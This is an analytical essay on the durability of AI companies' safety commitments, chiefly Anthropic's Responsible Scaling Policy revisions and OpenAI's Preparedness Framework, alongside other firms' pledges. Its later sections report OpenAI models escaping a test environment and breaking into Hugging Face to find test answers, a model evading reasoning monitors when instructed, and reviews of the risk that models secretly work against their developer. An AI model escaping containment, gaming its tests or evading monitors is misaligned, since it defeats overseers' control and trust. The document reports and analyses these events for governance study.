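The AMA fought the case for more than six years, which suggests that its leaders still wanted at least some control over advertising. But in 1976, after the complaint, the association had adopted a more permissive reading of its old rule, so they were no longer defending all of it. The lawsuit is also weak evidence of what ordinary members thought. Many doctors still refused to advertise after 1982, so part of the norm survived as a personal standard, but the association could no longer punish colleagues who disagreed.

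Doctors' support for the ban did not protect it and may have made it more vulnerable. If doctors had ignored the ban, it would hardly have restrained trade, and the commission would have had little reason to challenge it. A doctor who independently decides not to advertise runs no such legal risk. Four decades later, the members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance faced a legal theory similar to the one used against the ban.

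### The lack of a wider count

Researchers have studied hundreds of treaties, alliances and cartels, but there is no well-known statistical study of how long professional norms last. Such a study would be hard to do because, although written codes have dates, many norms were never written down, and those that fail quickly leave little trace.

The three cases, which ended in 1975, 2021 and 1982, cannot fill the gap. The table treats them as if they were a sample and assumes a constant hazard rate.

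| Norms counted | Endings | Years in force | Hazard a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 178 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Moratorium and embryo limit | 2 | 43 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| The same two, with the embryo limit counted only from 2016 | 2 | 5.6 | 36% | 2 years |

The half-life ranges from two years to four decades depending on which years are counted, even before allowing for chance. The three cases are also famous and have clear ends, so they leave out norms that are still in force, such as medical confidentiality, and norms that professionals announced and then ignored.

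The cases also cannot show why a norm held. Grace lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought had mattered at Asilomar, including the small size of the field, the support of funders, the fear of legislation and a film of a Michael Crichton thriller about a deadly microbe. One moratorium is not enough to tell which of these factors a future pause would need.

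## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

A company that writes its own safety policy can relax it with only its board's approval, whereas a profession has to persuade its members before relaxing a rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes, which makes the policy easier to track than most AI commitments.

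The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready.

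### Eight revisions

One way to classify a revision is by the conduct it newly allows or rules out. It weakens the policy if it allows conduct that would have violated the old text, whatever the reason for the change, and strengthens it if it rules out conduct that would have complied. Many revisions do both, and some do neither.

| Version | In force from | Lowered or dropped | Raised or added | Overall |
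|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; broader competitor clause | Threshold for AI that advances AI research; a written case that each model is well short of the thresholds | Mixed |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | None | Weaker |
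| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment; security against state hackers; the lower AI-research threshold | Risk Reports, published safety goals, some external review | Weaker on restraint, stronger on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | None | None | Neutral |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None | Powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Stronger |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | | Unclear |
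| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI-research threshold; fewer employees see unredacted reports | Duty to disclose every redaction | Mixed |

Five of the eight revisions lowered at least one requirement, and five raised at least one. From version 3.0 on, nearly everything Anthropic added concerned disclosure and oversight rather than limits on what it may train or release.

Before releasing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with version 1 and found four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold margin between current models and dangerous ones, and the new version dropped that requirement. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible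 rules. If every breach counted as the end of a commitment, version 1 would have ended within a year because of a three-day delay. But when a company changes a rule to match what it was already doing, its policy can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it.

Version 2.2 changed only a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the month it first had to meet the standard.

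The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the least stable part of the policy. Anthropic introduced it in version 2.0, split it in two in version 2.1, kept only the harder half in version 3.0, and redefined it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July change, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster but overall progress is no quicker than before because other sources of progress have slowed. Repeated redefinition looks suspicious when a company is getting close to a limit, but that is also when a vague definition causes the most trouble, because the company has to apply it.

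### The pause commitment

Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence. Version 2.0 replaced this narrow exception with one that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised in that case to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

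The clause was in a footnote, while the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that promise from the policy's language in February 2026.

The pause commitment lasted 29 months before Anthropic withdrew it, or 13 months if weakening counts as an ending. The weakening came in October 2024, after which a single careless rival could have released Anthropic from the commitment.

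Neither figure shows whether Anthropic would have kept the promise under pressure, because the company never publicly faced a choice between pausing and breaking it. The closest thing to a test came in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models. The safeguards were ready, so it didn't need to pause. Their readiness counts in the policy's favour, since Anthropic had to develop new filters to meet the standard.

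Anthropic rewrote the policy when the next test of its pause commitment was close. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both that threshold and the pause commitment. Anthropic had first noted the difficulty with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, so if the count starts when its models came close to the threshold, the commitment lasted only a few months.

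### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels because it might be unable to meet their requirements alone. It quoted a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the test results were often too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

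The policy's main argument is about collective action. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

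The argument depends on two probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the chance of catastrophe if Anthropic and its rivals all continue, and $p_2$ the chance if Anthropic stops and they continue. Stopping alone raises the risk if $p_2 > p_1$. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested figures equivalent to $p_1 = 20$ per cent and $p_2 = 40$ per cent, which would mean that stopping alone doubles the risk. These figures are guesses, and both probabilities depend partly on what Anthropic does.

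Anthropic's own progress can raise $p_1$ by making its rivals hurry. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this is worth it because a leading company can draw others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that such a company draws others into a race towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices on offer are woefully inadequate.

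A pause could also lower $p_2$. Williams and Freund point out that a leading developer that stopped would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, which might prompt the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. The effect would be hard to predict, but an argument that assumes rivals and governments would not change their behaviour leaves out one of the main reasons for making the promise.

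Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the case for if-then commitments in his 2024 primer, led the development of version 3.0. In a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise, he said the new version's biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. Another reason for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

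The incentive problem applies to every if-then commitment when the company that must pay for the safeguards also interprets the tests. This is as much a reason to give the decision to someone else as to drop the promise. Anthropic wrote that there were no well-established organisations to do even the outside reviews introduced in version 3.0. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organisations would have helped to create them.

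### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unilateral commitments are fairly modest, and the main one is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. For instance, a developer whose models can automate AI research should be able to make a strong argument that even the best-resourced state could not steal those models and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

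A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals with target dates. Anthropic states that these are not "hard commitments", though it promises to grade its own progress. It has met several. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks that was meant to match everything outside participants in its reward programme could find. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but would not break a promise, so the Roadmap's goals can't be counted in the same way as the old commitments.

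Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that covers its released models and some internal ones, and explains why the company went ahead despite the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if it is past the high threshold for automated AI research.

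The competitor clause has effectively been turned around. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Under version 3, it starts from weaker ones and promises to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. It will delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained;
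- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Neither situation seems likely soon. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes a clear lead hard to establish. The second situation requires all the relevant competitors to behave well, so one careless developer is still enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay.

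### A misleading promise or an honest correction

Some critics thought that Anthropic had broken a firm promise. Others accepted that the promise had always had an exception, but objected that Anthropic had let people believe otherwise. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression. The two complaints rest on different readings of the old policy, but both are reasons to trust the new commitments less.

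Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves rather than the centre, reacted badly at first but became more positive after studying the details. They still thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking such a promise would attract scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, while publishing a report that admits high risk and defends going ahead would not cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

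Williams and Freund changed their minds mainly because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which added transparency that partly made up for what Anthropic had dropped. The new reports explained decisions about internal models more systematically than any other leading developer did, though Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. Williams and Freund also preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and then used the competitor clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They worried less than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because of that clause and partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

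Their scepticism matters for any forecast. If informed observers already doubted that Anthropic would pause, the promise had lost much of its value before its removal in February 2026, and that date overstates how long it offered protection.

Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder. Amodei's November essay proposes federal law on risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and the speed of AI development. Williams and Freund also suggested less demanding unilateral promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals. Version 3.4 contains no such minimum, although by November Amodei had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

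### What survived

The ASL-3 protections have been in force since May 2025. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, security for the model weights, and limits on who can use the models without the classifiers. Every 3.x version of the policy still includes the promise to maintain these protections.

But in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that a problem with its classifiers had left a gap in this protection for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists. The company then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A count based only on the policy's text would treat the commitment as intact throughout those months. Outsiders learned of the problem through a report that the old policy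 had not required, which shows a benefit of the newer reporting duties.

Anthropic has kept to the reporting schedule so far. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in mid-August, just inside the six-month limit. The second report is 186 pages long.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, has gained influence. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Version 3.2 also gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted with disapproval in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. The trustees are the people best placed to defend the commitments, but they can't stop Anthropic from rewriting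 the policy, because the board approves changes and only has to consult the Trust.

### METR's reviews

METR, the evaluation group that surveyed the twelve frameworks, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In its first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

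In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to block publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

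Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the next assessment, which was much more thorough. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

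The policy's threshold is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. The interval includes 2, so the measurements alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

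In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Even after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic still had some reason to describe a result as below the threshold, because crossing it brought extra duties and bad publicity.

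Readers cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered to its findings. The public now depends on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, which is better than depending on Anthropic alone.

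### The threshold and the training delay

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, though the policy allows either basis. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, described the step as activating part of the policy.

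The declaration fits the argument that companies will be more candid about thresholds if crossing one doesn't force them to stop. But METR had just said a crossing was plausible, and a company about to sell shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors. One case cannot show which of these mattered most.

Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards for such a capability or stop, unless it used the competitor clause. Anthropic dropped this commitment less than nine months before the kind of situation it was written for. Version 3.4 instead requires security research, central records of AI development, systematic tests of model behaviour, stronger internal attempts to defeat the safeguards, and external review of Risk Reports.

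Anthropic then delayed training anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which Lotz reports Anthropic would extend if needed. The company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still called a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He did write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding that.

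A company can evidently pause without having promised to, just as some firms kept their environmental practices after giving up the certificate. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions of this delay itself, and can end it on its own judgement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a sham pause. The delay also seems to have done the company little harm with investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if a pause were long and expensive.

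Two deadlines will soon test the newer commitments. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February. If that report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, the Responsible Scaling Policy will require a full external review for the first time.

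## Other company pledges on computing power, military use and pausing

Anthropic logs every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other companies have made many of their promises in blog posts, usage policies and licences, and have sometimes changed them without announcing it, so some dates are approximate. The table tracks each pledge from publication to the first event that ended or weakened it.

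| Pledge | Start | End or first weakening | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Removed, February 2025 | 80 |
| OpenAI: no military use | By March 2023 | Removed, January 2024 | At least 10 |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for one safety team | July 2023 | Team dissolved, May 2024 | 10 |
| Meta: no military use of its Llama models | July 2023 | Exception for US national security, November 2024 | 16 |
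| OpenAI: no further development of models at critical risk | December 2023 | Competitor clause, April 2025 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind: hold models back if safeguards are not ready | May 2024 | Made dependent on other developers, February 2025 | 9 |
| Meta: stop developing models at critical risk | February 2025 | Weakened by June 2026 | At most 16 |
| xAI: no release of models that lie in over half of tests | August 2025 | Breach, August 2025 | Under 1 |
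| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | Before 2026 | Still in force in September 2026 | Censored |

Google's promise on weapons lasted 80 months, and none of the others that ended is known to have lasted more than 16 months. These nine pledges are not a random sample, because broken pledges attract more attention than kept ones.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

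In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team never received anything close to this, according to six people familiar with its work. It got its computing power from the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more.

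The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that his staff had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever stopped working with the team after that dispute, which left the team without the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power.

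The wording was loose enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing power at the end, a shortfall in the first ten months did not break the promise. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total after three years.

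OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Measured to the dissolution, the pledge lasted ten months. If the sources are right, OpenAI was in breach earlier, possibly from the first day. The four-year term does not end until July 2027, so a count of formal withdrawals could still list the pledge as in force.

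By 2026 OpenAI was using substantial computing power for automated monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing with tools, though it had not promised a set share for this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitors use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models they monitor. That is a share of certain workloads rather than of the company's whole capacity, so it does not make up for the 2023 promise. Monitoring also has a stronger claim on the budget than long-term research did, because OpenAI now requires it before such training and testing can go ahead.

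### Limits on military use

In June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It left room for other military work. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. In February 2025 it removed both bans and promised instead to use human oversight and respect international law.

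OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Meta kept a ban on military use in the licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, but in November 2024 it exempted American agencies and contractors working on national security. Because the ban's text is still in the licence, a count of deleted commitments would not include Meta's change, even though the exemption covers some of the most likely military users.

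The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, lists Anthropic alongside these three as a company that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course. Anthropic sought military work but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and lost a $200 million contract over the dispute, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

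In response, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security under two laws in March 2026. President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The courts have divided over these measures. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that a customer may reject a supplier's terms but may not use unrelated powers to punish the supplier for them.

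A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable, accepting Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The company was considering an appeal to the full court and had not changed its limits.

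Few AI pledges have been tested so directly. Most have survived because nobody offered the company much to break them, whereas Anthropic could have kept the contract by giving way. It refused, though it had withdrawn its commitment to pause only weeks earlier. It may have treated the two commitments differently because a company acting alone can achieve more by limiting use than by pausing. Rivals can undo much of the benefit of a lone pause by continuing development, but they cannot make Claude control a weapon if Anthropic refuses to allow it.

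Even so, the Pentagon can buy a different model, and Anthropic's limits still allow a good deal of military work. The Future of Life Institute describes a reported link between the company's technology and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 campaign. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that it did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

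### How rivals came into the pause pledges

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical risk after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI promised to release only models rated medium or below, and to continue developing only those rated high or below.

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. The change is smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it presented this as a retreat from the promise not to release anything above medium risk. The old ratings already gave credit for safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have qualified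 as medium.

The competitor clause is a clearer weakening. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and may then act only if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
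- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

These conditions are stricter than a general right to match rivals, and the duty to acknowledge the change publicly makes it harder for OpenAI to use the clause quietly. But the required level of protection depends on the least careful developer. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can stay ahead of it with very modest ones. The condition on overall risk is also easier to meet once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, because another one adds less risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

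Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to prevent the model from becoming dangerous before it was protected. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, one reviewer considers the earlier pause commitments effectively void. Google has also strengthened the framework, which now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company.

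In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model might no longer count once a rival had released one that could do the same. The index reports that Meta had backslid on this pledge by June 2026, but also that it had done more detailed work on identifying risks and had added provisions on loss of control.

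xAI set itself an unusually precise limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. A number makes a breach easy to identify, but it also gives the company a target to land just below.

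### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, which together covered 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give an indicator. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

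The institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share serious concerns about advanced AI. These views matter most when weighing the grades, which rest on judgement, and the panel's view that the changes "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They matter less to the question of whether companies changed their texts, since anyone can check that for OpenAI and Anthropic by comparing versions.

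The finding groups changes of different sizes. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, while OpenAI kept a promise to halt and added an exception. A more sympathetic panel might have described OpenAI's change as an honest account of what the company would do under competition. The evidence ends a few weeks before OpenAI's promise was first seriously tested.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

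OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

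In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated only High. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reports that several outside specialists said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnson, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, agreed but said this could be disputed, since the flaws may not have covered "all severity levels". That objection applies only to the first route to the threshold. The second route does not mention severity and better fits an attack that the models devised themselves over several days. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the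 models had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI then slowed down in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pauses reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra, another unreleased model, is Critical, and pauses work on it that lacks stronger security |
| 18 August | Announces that its largest planned training run is on hold |
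| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

Whether this kept the promise is debatable. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the stricter controls on the same day as the warning about Astra, so on that reading OpenAI complied. But taken literally, "halt further development" would mean stopping all work on Astra, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs under the new controls. The company decided when the threshold applied, which work could continue and when the safeguards were good enough. The release came only 27 days after the first warning.

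The pause did involve real security work, which OpenAI wrote had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had previously missed some training runs in which models could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56 per cent of simulated tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to obtain forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

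OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it applied the 2025 threshold to Astra and announced in August that it would revise the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate governance framework for its legal duties, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, a broader scope than the original focus on deployment.

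OpenAI's arrangements for carrying out the promise are also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle biological, cyber and other risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety.

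OpenAI and its critics had argued earlier about what the framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for using such a model widely inside the company. OpenAI argued that these safeguards were required only if the model could also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its explanation of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so the critics seem to have the better reading. Gallagher, whose essay draws on the Midas Project's tracking, points out that no independent body could settle the question before the release. Google faced a similar complaint that month over whether its existing tests covered a much improved version of its Deep Think model, and it eventually said it had run additional tests.

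### Support for a pause if others join

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's description of the proposals, a pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company promised to pause first. The proposals also did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

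Public statements endorsing a joint pause are useful signals to governments, since a company that has made one will find it harder to oppose a pause later. They are very weak commitments, however, because if every company waits for all the others, any one of them can prevent the pause. If five developers each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all five would agree only 33 per cent of the time. Government pressure could raise that figure by pushing the companies to act together, but a dispute between the United States and China could just as easily lower it.

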